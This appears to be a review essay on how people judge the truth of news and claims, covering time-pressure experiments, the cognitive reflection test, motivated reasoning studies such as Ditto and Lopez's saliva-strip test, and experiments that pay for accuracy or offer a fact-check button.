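Even quick checks take a lot of time if people make enough of them. At a second and a half each, checking a thousand claims would take about 25 minutes, and most of the claims might be true. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that trusting repetition is a rational response to sources that are mostly reliable. In its formal model, believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate when the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. A reader of a careful encyclopedia may therefore lose very little by relying on familiarity for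 minor questions. The same habit does more harm when the most often repeated claims are false.

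## Time-pressure experiments and thinking-style studies on judging news

Many people care whether a headline makes their party look good, but few care about the answer to a trivia question such as whether the cheetah or the leopard is the fastest land animal. Experiments on news, unlike those on trivia, can therefore test whether people use extra thought to find out what is true or to defend what their side believes.

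Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people believe false news because they do not think about it enough, a view they summed up in the title of a 2019 paper, *Lazy, not biased*. If they are right, thinking more should make people less likely to believe false headlines, whichever party the headlines favour, without making them doubt true ones. Dan Kahan is a leading defender of the rival account, that people think in order to protect their political identity. On that account, thinking more should make people readier to accept headlines that suit their side and to reject headlines that don't, whether or not the headlines are true. Persuading people to make more effort could then leave them more divided and no better informed.

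### Answering twice

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested these predictions in two experiments. In the main one, 1,012 participants judged 16 political headlines, half of them true. Most participants first had seven seconds to say whether a headline accurately described a real event, while remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the same headline again and gave a final answer, with no time limit and no dots to remember. A comparison group judged each headline once, without restrictions. The other experiment, a preliminary one, had 623 different participants and used politically neutral headlines.

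On the second try, people believed fewer false headlines but about as many true ones. The estimates imply that reconsidering cut the odds of believing a false headline by about a third, so someone who at first believed 30% of them would then believe about 23%. This happened even though reading a headline a second time might have made it seem truer, through the illusory truth effect.

Participants also accepted headlines that favoured their own party more readily than headlines that favoured the other. This partisan bias was as strong in the hurried answers as in the considered ones. The estimated change was 0.004 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.17), on a scale where belief in false headlines fell by 0.38. The experiment could have missed a small change in partisan bias, but probably not one as large as 0.38.

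People who have to answer twice may take the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. This is less of a worry here because the comparison group answered only once and still believed fewer false headlines than the hurried participants did. However, Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and it complicates the result for true news, because hurried participants were less likely than the comparison group to believe true headlines that favoured the other party.

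First answers also seemed to influence final ones. When headlines favoured the other party, people who first answered in a hurry gave less accurate final answers than the comparison group, who answered only once. A rushed first judgement may therefore cause some errors that later reflection does not correct.

### Six seconds and no memory task

The experiment combined the dots with the deadline, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, used a deadline alone. They showed 760 Americans 32 political headlines and paid five pence for each correct judgement. Half the participants had six seconds per headline and the rest had no time limit.

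Accuracy was 72.7% without the deadline and 69.6% with it. The deadline reduced accuracy by similar amounts for true and false news, so it lowered discernment without changing response bias, which leaned towards answering "false" in both groups. It did not change partisan bias either.

The result for true news bears on whether people accept claims by default. If rejecting a claim takes an extra, effortful step, hurried people should be more inclined to answer "true", making more mistakes about false headlines but fewer about true ones. Participants in the 2022 experiment made more mistakes about both, as one would expect if hurrying only left them with less information to judge by. The final answers in the 2020 experiment fit the idea of default acceptance better, but its comparison between groups is closer to the 2022 result. The studies also differed in that Sultan and colleagues paid participants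 for accuracy and left out headlines that nearly everyone had judged correctly or incorrectly in earlier research.

More recent evidence is also mixed. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026), participants rated current headlines on their smartphones during the day. A seven-second limit made false news seem more accurate but did not affect ratings of true news. Hurried participants also rated more false headlines "extremely likely" to be accurate, so they were not just moving toward the middle of the scale. But the second experiment in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments* (2026) limited the time people had to come up with reasons, and this made no reliable difference to how credible they found the news.

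Deadlines may cut short reading as well as thinking. Bago and colleagues chose seven seconds because it was the average time people had needed to read a headline in an earlier test. In a pilot for the 2022 experiment, people with no deadline typically took 6.9 seconds to read a headline and answer. Some of the hurried participants may therefore have answered before reading the whole headline, which would have kept them from checking all of it against what they knew.

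In experiments by Nadarevic and colleagues, a deadline of about a second did not make people worse at judging trivia. One reason for the difference could be that participants had already heard or read the statement before the timing began. Another could be that a single fact can settle a trivia question, whereas few readers have a stored fact about an event that is new to them. They must judge whether the story is plausible, whether the wording sounds like journalism and whether they trust the outlet. Combining these weak clues probably takes longer than recalling a fact such as which animal is fastest.

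Still, lack of time explains only a small share of the mistakes. In the 2022 experiment, people who had no time limit and earned money for being right misjudged 27% of the headlines, though they may not have used the extra time.

### What the cognitive reflection test measures

Researchers have also compared people who tend to think more with people who tend to think less, usually by giving them the cognitive reflection test. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes a sample of 1,750 American adults in which only 13% got it right.

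People who do well on the test are usually better at telling true headlines from false ones. The time-pressure experiments suggest that this isn't only because they stop to question a headline, as they stop to question "10 cents", though that is the simplest explanation. In the 2022 experiment, high scorers had about the same advantage with a six-second limit as without one. Bago and colleagues found that the advantage grew when people could reconsider, but it was already there in their hurried first answers. High scorers must therefore have some other strength as well, such as more knowledge of the news or better first impressions.

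The test also measures several things at once. Solving the bat-and-ball problem takes some arithmetic as well as a willingness to doubt one's first answer. Some researchers use versions with fewer numbers, which ask, for example, what place you are in if you overtake the person in second place. (The answer is second.) But people who click through a survey carelessly will probably do badly on any version, and on the headlines too, so carelessness alone could produce a correlation. The correlation therefore shows who is likely to judge news well, but not that making someone think harder would improve their judgement. Testing that requires an experiment, and the experiments with deadlines found fairly small effects.

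### More accurate and more partisan

Kahan's case for the rival account rests on what people stand to lose. One person's mistaken belief about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so checking it has almost no value for that person. But disagreeing with friends about it can make that person seem foolish or disloyal, which can be a large loss. Kahan argues that people who are good at effortful thinking will use it to avoid this larger loss.

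To test this, Kahan had the 1,750 Americans take the reflection test and then say, on a six-point scale, how far they agreed that it was good evidence of open-mindedness. Some had first read that people who accept the evidence for climate change tend to do better on the test, and others had read the reverse:

| What participants read | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about climate change | 3.0 | 3.0 |
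| People who accept the evidence score higher | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| People who reject the evidence score higher | 2.6 | 3.1 |

People on both sides thought better of the test when they had read that their own side scored higher on it. Kahan then compared people who had solved two of the three problems with people who had solved none. When participants had read that people who reject the evidence score higher, the partisan gap in calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider among the high scorers. When they had read the opposite, it was only 8 points wider, which could easily be chance. The theory predicted that high scorers would be more partisan in both of these two conditions, but they clearly were in only one.

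The participants also knew almost nothing about the test they were judging, so their task differed from checking a claim against a known fact. Someone who believes that their own side is more open-minded has some reason to doubt a test that suggests otherwise, even if they only want the truth.

Studies of headlines have been less favourable to Kahan. *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) included "hyperpartisan" headlines, which report real events in a slanted way. One announced that Donald Trump had said "stupid things" on television, without explaining what they were. Such headlines leave more room for interpretation than invented ones, so political motives should influence people's judgments of them more. Of the 1,973 participants, 985 judged the headlines' accuracy and the rest said which ones they would share.

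On Kahan's account, high scorers should have been especially ready to accept false or slanted headlines that favoured their own side, but Ross and colleagues did not find this for either party. People with higher scores were generally better at telling true headlines from false ones. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.42, so the test accounted for 2% to 18% of the variation in discernment. The one partial exception was in one of the two samples. Among people in that sample who preferred Trump to Hillary Clinton, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to believe true headlines that favoured Republicans, but less likely to believe true headlines that favoured Democrats.

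The largest analysis of the question, *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), partly supports both sides. It pooled 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. People who scored higher on the reflection test had clearly better discernment (estimated effect 0.66, 95% credible interval 0.52 to 0.81), but also slightly stronger partisan bias (0.16, interval 0.09 to 0.24). Education had no reliable relationship with discernment, so the test was not simply a proxy for education.

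It may seem odd that the same people can be better judges and more biased ones, but discernment and response bias are separate quantities. Take two invented readers. One has a discernment (*d′*) of 1.0, and a bias (*c*) of −0.1 for headlines that favour their party and +0.1 for headlines that favour the other. The second reader is more reflective, with a discernment of 1.6 and biases of −0.25 and +0.25. They would call these shares of headlines true:

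| | Own side, true | Own side, false | Other side, true | Other side, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reflective reader | 73% | 34% | 66% | 27% |
| More reflective reader | 85% | 29% | 71% | 15% |

The more reflective reader is more accurate about every kind of headline, but favours their own side by 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for the less reflective reader. Reflection would therefore look helpful in a study that measured only accuracy, and polarising in one that measured only the partisan gap. If the real pattern resembles this one, reflection helps overall, though it helps least with false headlines that favour the reader's own side.

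Sultan and colleagues advise caution about the stronger partisan bias, because the effect is small and some large studies did not find it. Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2023), in *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, had 1,353 people judge statements by Argentine politicians. Participants were much more inclined to believe politicians they supported. High scorers on the reflection test were slightly more sceptical in general, but they were not reliably more discerning or more partisan. The statements did not name a news outlet, so high scorers in other studies may do better partly because they make better use of the outlet's name.

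A correlation between reflection and partisan bias also does not show that thinking causes the bias. In both time-pressure experiments, partisan bias was equally strong whether or not people had time to think. In the 2022 experiment, people who scored high on reflection were reliably more partisan only when they had no deadline, as Kahan would predict, but the difference between the two conditions was too small to be reliable. High scorers may follow politics more closely and have firmer ideas about which stories are plausible, in which case their bias would not depend on how long they think about a headline.

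### Why people doubt true news

People asked to judge news in studies tend to believe too little of it, the opposite of what we would expect if they accepted claims by default. In the meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay, people rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 comparisons, but they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Most of this doubt concerned news that favoured the other party, for which the lean towards disbelief was 0.58 standard deviations. People showed no reliable lean in either direction for news that favoured their own party.

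This does not refute the idea that people accept claims by default, because being asked about accuracy can itself prompt people to check, as it seemed to in the experiments by Brashier and colleagues. Someone scrolling through a feed isn't asked about accuracy, and may be less discerning and less doubtful than the same person in an experiment.

The experimental setting gives participants other reasons for doubt. About half the headlines in a typical experiment are false, far more than most people see in their news, and participants may suspect this. Participants doubted headlines with pictures more than plain ones, perhaps because pictures make headlines look like social media posts, which people trust less. If undecided people guess from what they know about the situation, as Street and Kingstone suggested, they may well guess "false" in a study with many dubious headlines.

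Whether people lean towards believing or doubting news also depends on which headlines researchers choose. Most researchers take false headlines from fact-checking websites, which may pick stories that are easy to recognise as false. In three articles, with 10,170 participants in total, researchers instead collected fresh headlines automatically from news outlets. Those participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and tended to believe too much. In the 2024 analysis, participants showed no overall lean in either direction, but they leaned towards belief in some experiments and doubt in others. People's ability to tell true news from false is therefore much better established than any general tendency to believe or doubt it.

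### Using a belief and setting it aside

A deadline makes people slightly less discerning but doesn't change their partisan bias. One explanation is that people can apply a familiar belief quickly and with little attention, even under a deadline. Barton, Fugelsang and Smilek (2009), in *Inhibiting beliefs demands attention*, measured how much attention applying a belief takes.

In their first experiment, 24 students decided which of two causes was more likely to explain an outcome. In one problem, they imagined being a professor who wanted to know whether studying or eating cornflakes led to success in exams. Figures on the screen supported one cause, the other, or both equally. In other problems the causes were invented, so the students had no beliefs to draw on. On some trials they also had to remember an arrangement of four shapes while they decided. They remembered the shapes better when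 the causes were familiar, which suggests that reasoning with familiar beliefs left them more attention to spare.

The second experiment gave 24 other students similar problems but told them not to use their existing beliefs. This time, the students remembered the shapes worse when the causes were familiar. Trying to ignore their beliefs took attention, and it reduced the influence of those beliefs but did not remove it.

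Both samples were small. Invented causes may be harder to think about because they are strange, but that cannot explain why the pattern reversed when students tried to ignore what they believed. The result supports the view that comparing a claim with a familiar belief takes little effort. It also means that a strong belief can take effort to put aside when the evidence contradicts it. A reader who has always thought a politician dishonest will easily believe a headline about a bribe, and may need more effort to judge the evidence alone than to judge whether the story fits what they know.

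## How people examine claims they want to be true or false

A voter who thinks a politician is dishonest will often be pleased to read that the politician took a bribe. The voter's belief makes the story easy to accept, and wanting it to be true might do the same. The effort explanation, as described so far, assumes that people check claims to avoid being wrong. But people may also check a claim because they hope to find it false, or not check it because they like it.

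When people's wishes influence how they judge a claim, psychologists call it motivated reasoning. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that one person can have both at the same time. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may badly want to know the truth and also badly want the lump to be harmless.

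In many of the studies that Kunda reviewed, experimenters motivated people to be accurate by telling them they would have to justify their judgements. These people relied less on first impressions. The instruction helped only if it came before they saw the evidence, like the bonuses in the robbery experiments by Pantazi and colleagues. In one study, though, irrelevant details had more influence on people who expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they thought harder about everything.

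People who want to reach a particular conclusion cannot simply believe whatever they like. According to Kunda, they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. A student who wants to expect good grades may recall past successes more readily than failures, but this will not work for a student who has failed every exam. People do not notice that their search of memory is one-sided, so they still feel objective.

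### The paper strip that never changed colour

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested whether people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. In their first experiment, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, expecting to work with the one they chose. One student seemed likeable and the other dislikeable. Participants turned over cards with information about the students and could stop as soon as they had decided. Those who concluded that the dislikeable student was less intelligent needed less information than those who concluded that he was more intelligent.

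The other experiments used a sham medical test for an enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. Daniel Gilbert, the psychologist behind the experiments with made-up Hopi words, explains in a description reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* that the strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The result was therefore good news for the first group and bad news for the second.

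Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, report that people with bad news waited about 30 seconds longer before deciding that the test was complete, a long time for a test that supposedly took between ten seconds and two minutes. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more alternative explanations for the result. Ditto and Lopez found that these people were also more likely to test themselves again.

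Many studies of motivated reasoning measure only people's verdicts. Someone who calls an unwelcome test inaccurate may have examined it closely or dismissed it at a glance, and the rating looks the same either way. The number of cards, seconds and repeat tests measures the checking itself. Both groups also saw the same blank strip, so they differed only in what it meant and how soon they accepted it as final.

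In a 1998 follow-up, Ditto and four colleagues tested whether people who look harder at unwelcome information also notice more about its quality. Participants received a favourable or unfavourable evaluation from someone who had either been free to write anything or had followed instructions. Those who got a bad evaluation took the instructions into account, while those who got a good one largely ignored them. This extra sensitivity to the source of criticism disappeared when participants had to do a second task at the same time. This suggests that people need to make an effort to find a good reason to reject a claim, even if they may dislike it effortlessly.

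### Choosing the card that could disprove a rule

*Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) used a well-known logic puzzle to study how people check claims. In the original version, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. People often choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back, and leave out the 7. Usually only about 20% of people solve the puzzle, and offering them money helps little.

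In the first experiment, 44 students filled in a questionnaire that classified them as high or low in "emotional lability", how strong and changeable a person's emotions are. They then tested a randomly assigned claim about a group of monks and rabbis, either that everyone with low lability had died early or that everyone with high lability had. The four cards read "low emotional lability", "high emotional lability", "early death" and "late death", and students had to choose two.

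Among students whose own type was supposed to die early, 46% chose the right cards, compared with 10% of the others. Choosing two cards at random would succeed about 17% of the time. Most students in both groups chose the card for the type named in the rule. The first group did better because they more often added the "late death" card, which could reveal someone of that type who had lived long, contrary to the rule.

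Everyone turned over two cards, but the threatened students chose more useful ones. Dawson and colleagues explain this with a distinction that Gilovich had drawn. People who like a claim ask "Can I believe this?" and look for support, while people who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?" and look for an exception. The threatened students wanted the rule to be wrong, so they checked the cards that could disprove it. They had not necessarily become better at logic.

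In the second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes, such as "All women are bad drivers", and could choose any number of cards. Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52% answered correctly, compared with 16% of those testing one about another group. Familiarity with their own group does not seem to explain the difference, because it gave students no advantage with positive stereotypes, where only 14% answered correctly.

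That comparison deals with familiarity, but participants may also have done better because they already suspected the rule was false. A woman asked whether all women are bad drivers probably knows some good ones. Earlier studies that Dawson and colleagues cite found that people do somewhat better on the puzzle when they suspect a rule is false, even if they have no personal stake in it. This explanation fits the first experiment less well, because the students are unlikely to have had firm views about emotional monks.

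### Time spent on unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith studied opinions that people had held for some time. They asked 54 students to rate short arguments for and against seven policies or practices, including the death penalty and hitting children. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. The instructions stressed that students should judge how well the conclusion followed from the reason, not whether they agreed with it.

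On five of the seven issues, students took longer to read arguments they disagreed with and rated them as weaker, often about half as strong. When they later had three minutes to list their thoughts about a conclusion, they raised more objections if they opposed it. The two exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol. Students reported knowing relatively little about these two issues and having relatively weak feelings about them.

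Edwards and Smith explain the results with a two-stage model. Reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with them, the reader deliberately searches memory for ways to undermine it, which takes time. If there is no conflict, the reader accepts the argument more or less at face value. The model fits the evidence from the epistemic Stroop task that readers can notice a conflict with little effort, and it attributes most of the effort to the search that follows.

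A second experiment, with 85 students and a single argument against the death penalty, held knowledge of the subject roughly constant. Students who disagreed with the argument listed an average of 5.21 thoughts, and those who agreed listed 3.45. Students who disagreed and felt strongly about the issue produced the most objections, but they also repeated themselves more. In the first experiment, one student had written that gay couples could provide as much care as heterosexual couples, and then that they could provide as much "monitoring and monetary support". A long list of objections can therefore make it seem that someone has checked an argument more thoroughly than they have.

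*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) examined how people evaluate arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants again raised more objections to arguments from the other side, even though they had been asked to be even-handed. But they spent only one or two seconds longer on those arguments overall, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .068). The evidence that people raise more objections to opposing arguments is therefore stronger than the evidence that they spend much longer reading them.

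Participants could also choose which arguments to read, knowing only which organisation had supplied each one, and they tended to choose their own side's. People may thus avoid unwelcome arguments when they have a choice but examine them closely when they don't. However, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, ran three studies of consumer choices and found no bias towards favourable information before people had decided. It is also hard to interpret why people read the other side's arguments, because they may do so to find out what they need to rebut, as Hutmacher and colleagues note.

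Experiments on headlines present a problem for the two-stage model. If people reject the other party's headlines by deliberately searching for flaws, a deadline should reduce partisan bias, but it did not in the time-pressure experiments. Perhaps headlines contain so little to examine that readers judge them mainly by how well they fit existing beliefs.

### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

The main objection to calling any of this bias is that a surprising claim is more likely to be wrong. A reader should look harder for a mistake in the claim that a new diet cures blindness than in the claim that it causes weight loss, whatever they hope is true.

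Suppose that 80% of studies of a policy are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other 20% are flawed and equally likely to find that it works or that it doesn't. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that the policy works, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Both read a study that finds it works. For Ann, the chance of that finding was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Flawed studies account for 0.10 of this, so she should put the chance that this study is flawed at 0.10 / 0.82, or about 12%. For Ben, the chance of the finding was 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, so he should put the chance of a flaw at 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%.

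If either of them would lose 10 units by misjudging the study, a perfect check is worth about 1.2 units to Ann and 4.4 to Ben. When the check takes effort worth 2 units, Ben should examine the study and Ann should not, even if neither cares how it turns out.

Edwards and Smith make a similar argument about their own results, crediting the idea to Patrick Maher. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to look only when a fallacy is likely. They do not think this excuses everything their participants did. Searching this way is reasonable only if people formed their original beliefs sensibly, which seems doubtful for issues as heated as abortion. Repeating an objection also doesn't make it stronger.

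The objection also applies to the medical test. If participants trust the test, they might think they have a 95% chance of being healthy and that a strip that is going to turn green is equally likely to do so at any moment between ten seconds and two minutes. After 65 seconds with no change, they should still think there is about a 90% chance that the strip will turn green if green means healthy, but only about a 3% chance if green means deficient. Participants for whom green means healthy therefore have good reason to keep waiting, even without wishful thinking.

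The designs differ in how far they rule this out:

| Study | What differed | Could prior belief explain the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Smith; Taber and Lodge | Opinions people already held | Yes |
| Ditto and Lopez, medical test | Whether a blank strip was good or bad news | Yes, if people expected to be healthy |
| Dawson and colleagues, stereotypes | Whether a negative stereotype was about one's own group | Yes, if people knew of exceptions |
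| Dawson and colleagues, early death | Whether a randomly assigned rule threatened the student | Less easily, though few students expect to die early |
| Celniker and Ditto | Beliefs and wishes, measured separately | Only in part |

Experimenters can also try to make people want a claim to be true or false. *Motivated Reasoning* (2000) describes two experiments that gave people a preference for a brand and then showed them a message for or against it. People processed the message more systematically when it went against their new preference. A new preference lacks the history of a political opinion, but whatever made people prefer the brand may also have made them believe it was better.

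In a 2024 study described by Hutmacher and colleagues, Celniker and Ditto asked participants whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. Participants then judged the methods of an invented study, and some did so without knowing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgements. The design does not fully separate the two, since people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works.

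Celniker and Ditto separated wishes from beliefs better than most researchers have, but they measured people's verdicts on a study, not how much people checked it. Ditto and Lopez measured checking directly but did not separate wishes from expectations as well. The early-death experiment comes closest to doing both, but it had only 44 participants. The evidence that wishes influence judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do so by changing how much people check.

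### What researchers still dispute

Hutmacher and colleagues consider motivated reasoning a robust phenomenon but say its causes remain unclear. One dispute is over whether wishes change how much people think or how they think. On Ditto's view, people accept welcome information quickly and analyse unwelcome information at length. On the view associated with Kunda, they choose different comparisons or rules of inference depending on what they want to be true. For example, they may compare a politician they like with other politicians, but one they dislike with an ideal.

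Edwards and Smith treated the longer reading times they found as evidence against Kunda's view, but the results don't rule it out, because Kunda had explicitly allowed that directional goals might make reasoning longer or shorter. Both processes could also operate together. For example, someone who dislikes a study might spend longer on it and use the extra time to look for a stricter standard to judge it by.

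Hutmacher and colleagues describe a proposal that wishes do not affect the final step, in which people revise their beliefs after weighing the evidence. On this view, people influence their beliefs only indirectly, through the information they select and how they process it. If so, wishes affect beliefs mainly by changing how people check claims.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an unbiased evaluation of evidence. Some hold that people should weigh new evidence against what they already have good reason to believe, which makes some extra doubt about unwelcome findings rational. Others hold that people should judge a study's quality the same way whether or not they like its conclusion. Experiments can show which standard people follow, but they can't settle this disagreement.

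### Adding wishes to the value of a check

If wishes affect checking, the simple calculation of what a check is worth leaves something out. Let *V* be the value of the check for avoiding error, *P* the chance that it will overturn the claim, *W* how much the person would like to see the claim overturned, and *E* the effort. The net value of checking is then:

*V* + *P* × *W* − *E*

*W* is positive for an unwelcome claim, negative for a welcome one, and zero for someone who has no preference. Suppose that *V* is 1.5, *P* is 0.3, and *W* is +6 or −6 for people who care. The table shows the net value of checking as it gets easier:

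| Effort | No preference | Unwelcome claim | Welcome claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.3 | −2.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 |

When the effort is 2, only the person who dislikes the claim will check it. If the effort falls to 1, the person with no preference will check it too. The person who likes the claim would not check it even if doing so took no effort, so effort cannot explain that refusal. Making checking easier might therefore work well for claims people have no feelings about and poorly for claims they are glad to hear.

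Uneven checking can also distort what people believe even when each check is fair. Suppose someone reads 100 claims they want to be true and 100 they want to be false, and 30 in each group are false. If they correctly check every unwelcome claim and accept every welcome one unchecked, they will end up with 30 false beliefs, all of which they wanted to be true. They may still think they were careful, because they checked half of what they read.

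The extra term makes the account of effort more realistic, but researchers would also have to measure *W* before offering people a check on a claim. The formula also predicts that a large enough payment for accuracy should persuade people to check even the claims they like, because it raises *V* for welcome and unwelcome claims alike. In the example, with effort at 2, *V* would have to rise from 1.5 to more than 3.8.

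## Experiments that pay people to be accurate or charge them for checking

Paying people for correct answers should make them more accurate if they accept false claims because they don't care enough to check them, but it should make no difference if they lack the knowledge to check. Most experiments that use this logic concern political news, so they also test whether payment narrows the gap between what supporters of rival parties believe.

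A bonus can also change what people say without changing what they believe. Someone who knows that an embarrassing story about their party is true may call it false out of loyalty. Researchers call this cheerleading. When a false answer would lose them the bonus, the person answers honestly and looks more accurate without having checked anything. Others may guess what the fact-checkers who mark the answers would say. Researchers therefore need evidence of effort, such as longer response times or more searching, as well as better answers.

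### A dollar for judging headlines

In 2023, Rathje and colleagues published four experiments with 3,364 American participants. They noted that earlier payment studies had conflicting results, and that payment had increased belief in false news in one of them.

In the first experiment, 462 people judged 16 political headlines. Half the headlines were true. Half appealed more to one party, and the rest appealed more to the other. Some participants could earn 50 cents for 13 correct answers or a dollar for 15. They got 11.01 right on average, compared with 10.43 for participants who weren't offered a bonus. The improvement was small, and 11 correct answers were too few to earn any money.

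Payment had a larger effect on partisan bias, which Rathje and colleagues measured as the number of headlines people called true that favoured their own party, minus the number that favoured the other party. Payment reduced this difference from 1.91 to 1.31, or by 31%. The change came mainly from true headlines that favoured the other party. Unpaid participants believed 38% of these, and paid participants believed 52%. Across all four experiments, payment raised belief in such headlines by 0.47 standard deviations and in true headlines from people's own side by 0.17, but it did not reliably change belief in false headlines of either kind. True headlines from the other side left the most room for improvement, since people tend to doubt them more than they should.

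Rewards can also reduce accuracy. In the second experiment, some participants could earn up to a dollar for predicting which headlines their own party would like. Those who could earn money for both this and accuracy got about 10.4 headlines right, compared with 11.0 for those paid only for accuracy.

Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, by 0.16 standard deviations. If response times followed a normal curve, the average paid participant would be slower than about 56% of unpaid ones. This fits the idea that payment leads people to make a little more effort, though they may have spent the extra time wondering what a fact-checker would say.

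To test that possibility, Rathje and colleagues replaced the money with a message in their fourth experiment. They told people that most others value accuracy and that sharing false content harms a person's reputation, asked them to be as accurate as possible, and promised feedback on their performance. Belief in true news from the other party rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among people offered a bonus instead. Since the message group couldn't earn money by matching the fact-checkers, guessing for money probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

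Cheerleading is harder to rule out, because people might also stop doing it when they are simply asked to be accurate. But people who cheer for their party should also claim to believe false stories that flatter it, so payment should have reduced belief in those stories, and it did not. Paid participants may also have relied more on the names of news outlets, which appeared beside the headlines, and the outlets behind true headlines were more recognisable. The effects looked smaller when the researchers removed the names, but the experiment was too small to show whether this was chance.

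### Claims that only experts would know

In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) ran three experiments with a total of 1,344 American liberals and conservatives. They summarised 20 findings from academic journals in tweet-length messages, and reversed half of them so that they contradicted the evidence. Each message suited either liberal or conservative views. They used these messages instead of real headlines because participants might have seen real headlines before, or read corrections of them.

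In the first, with 350 people, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each mistake. In the second, with 402 people, the amount was $1.50. The table shows how often participants judged the claims true:

| | True, suits own side | True, suits other side | False, suits own side | False, suits other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no bonus | 68.1% | 40.0% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
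| Experiment 1: 10 cents | 65.8% | 46.5% | 41.8% | 25.2% |
| Experiment 2: no bonus | 63.1% | 33.0% | 51.2% | 20.0% |
| Experiment 2: $1.50 | 64.3% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 22.5% |

Payment reduced partisan differences by about 34% in the first experiment and 22% in the second, so most of the differences remained. Even when a wrong answer left people three dollars worse off than a right one, they were more likely to believe a false claim that suited them than a true one that did not. The experiments recruited people from different websites, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether larger stakes help, but the results show no sign that they do.

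Perhaps participants were unsure about most claims and used their politics to break the tie. The third experiment, with 592 people, tested this by changing what they could win or lose by calling a claim true. Calling it false neither earned nor cost anything. Someone who thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being true should call it true only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss

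Under generous terms, participants gained $1.50 for accepting a true claim and lost 50 cents for accepting a false one, so they should have accepted any claim that seemed more than 25% likely. Under strict terms, with the two amounts swapped, they should have accepted only claims that seemed more than 75% likely. If politics swayed people only when they were undecided, the strict terms should have removed most of the bias, because they could then safely answer "false".

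Compared with no bonus, the strict terms reduced bias by 39% for true claims and 44% for false ones, and the generous terms reduced it by 27% and 36%. Most of the bias remained under both, and Stein and colleagues conclude that people often held these beliefs with confidence. However, they infer that confidence from people's choices, and the somewhat larger reductions under strict terms suggest that politics sometimes decided the answer when people were otherwise undecided.

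The two research teams got similar results, but Rathje and colleagues emphasize that payment removed about 30% of partisan bias, while Stein and colleagues emphasize that most of it remained. The remaining bias could come from differences in what people know or from wishful reasoning they don't notice. Payment can't distinguish between these explanations, because people who feel objective don't know which of their answers to change.

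### Counting the checks

In *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025) asked 662 Americans to judge whether 18 stories from the fact-checking website Snopes were true or false. Everyone received a flat fee of $3, and half also earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Some participants also had a "Verify the news" button, which they could use up to nine times to reveal whether a story was true or false.

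| | Stories judged correctly | Stories checked |
|---|---|---|
| No button, no bonus | 53.6% | – |
| No button, bonus | 54.2% | – |
| Button, no bonus | 72.1% | 40.1% |
| Button, bonus | 72.5% | 38.8% |

The button improved accuracy by about 18 percentage points, and the bonus had no reliable effect on accuracy or checking. If people without a bonus were right about all of the 40.1% of stories they checked and 53.6% of the others, they would get 72.2% right overall. That is almost exactly the observed figure, so this calculation accounts for the improvement.

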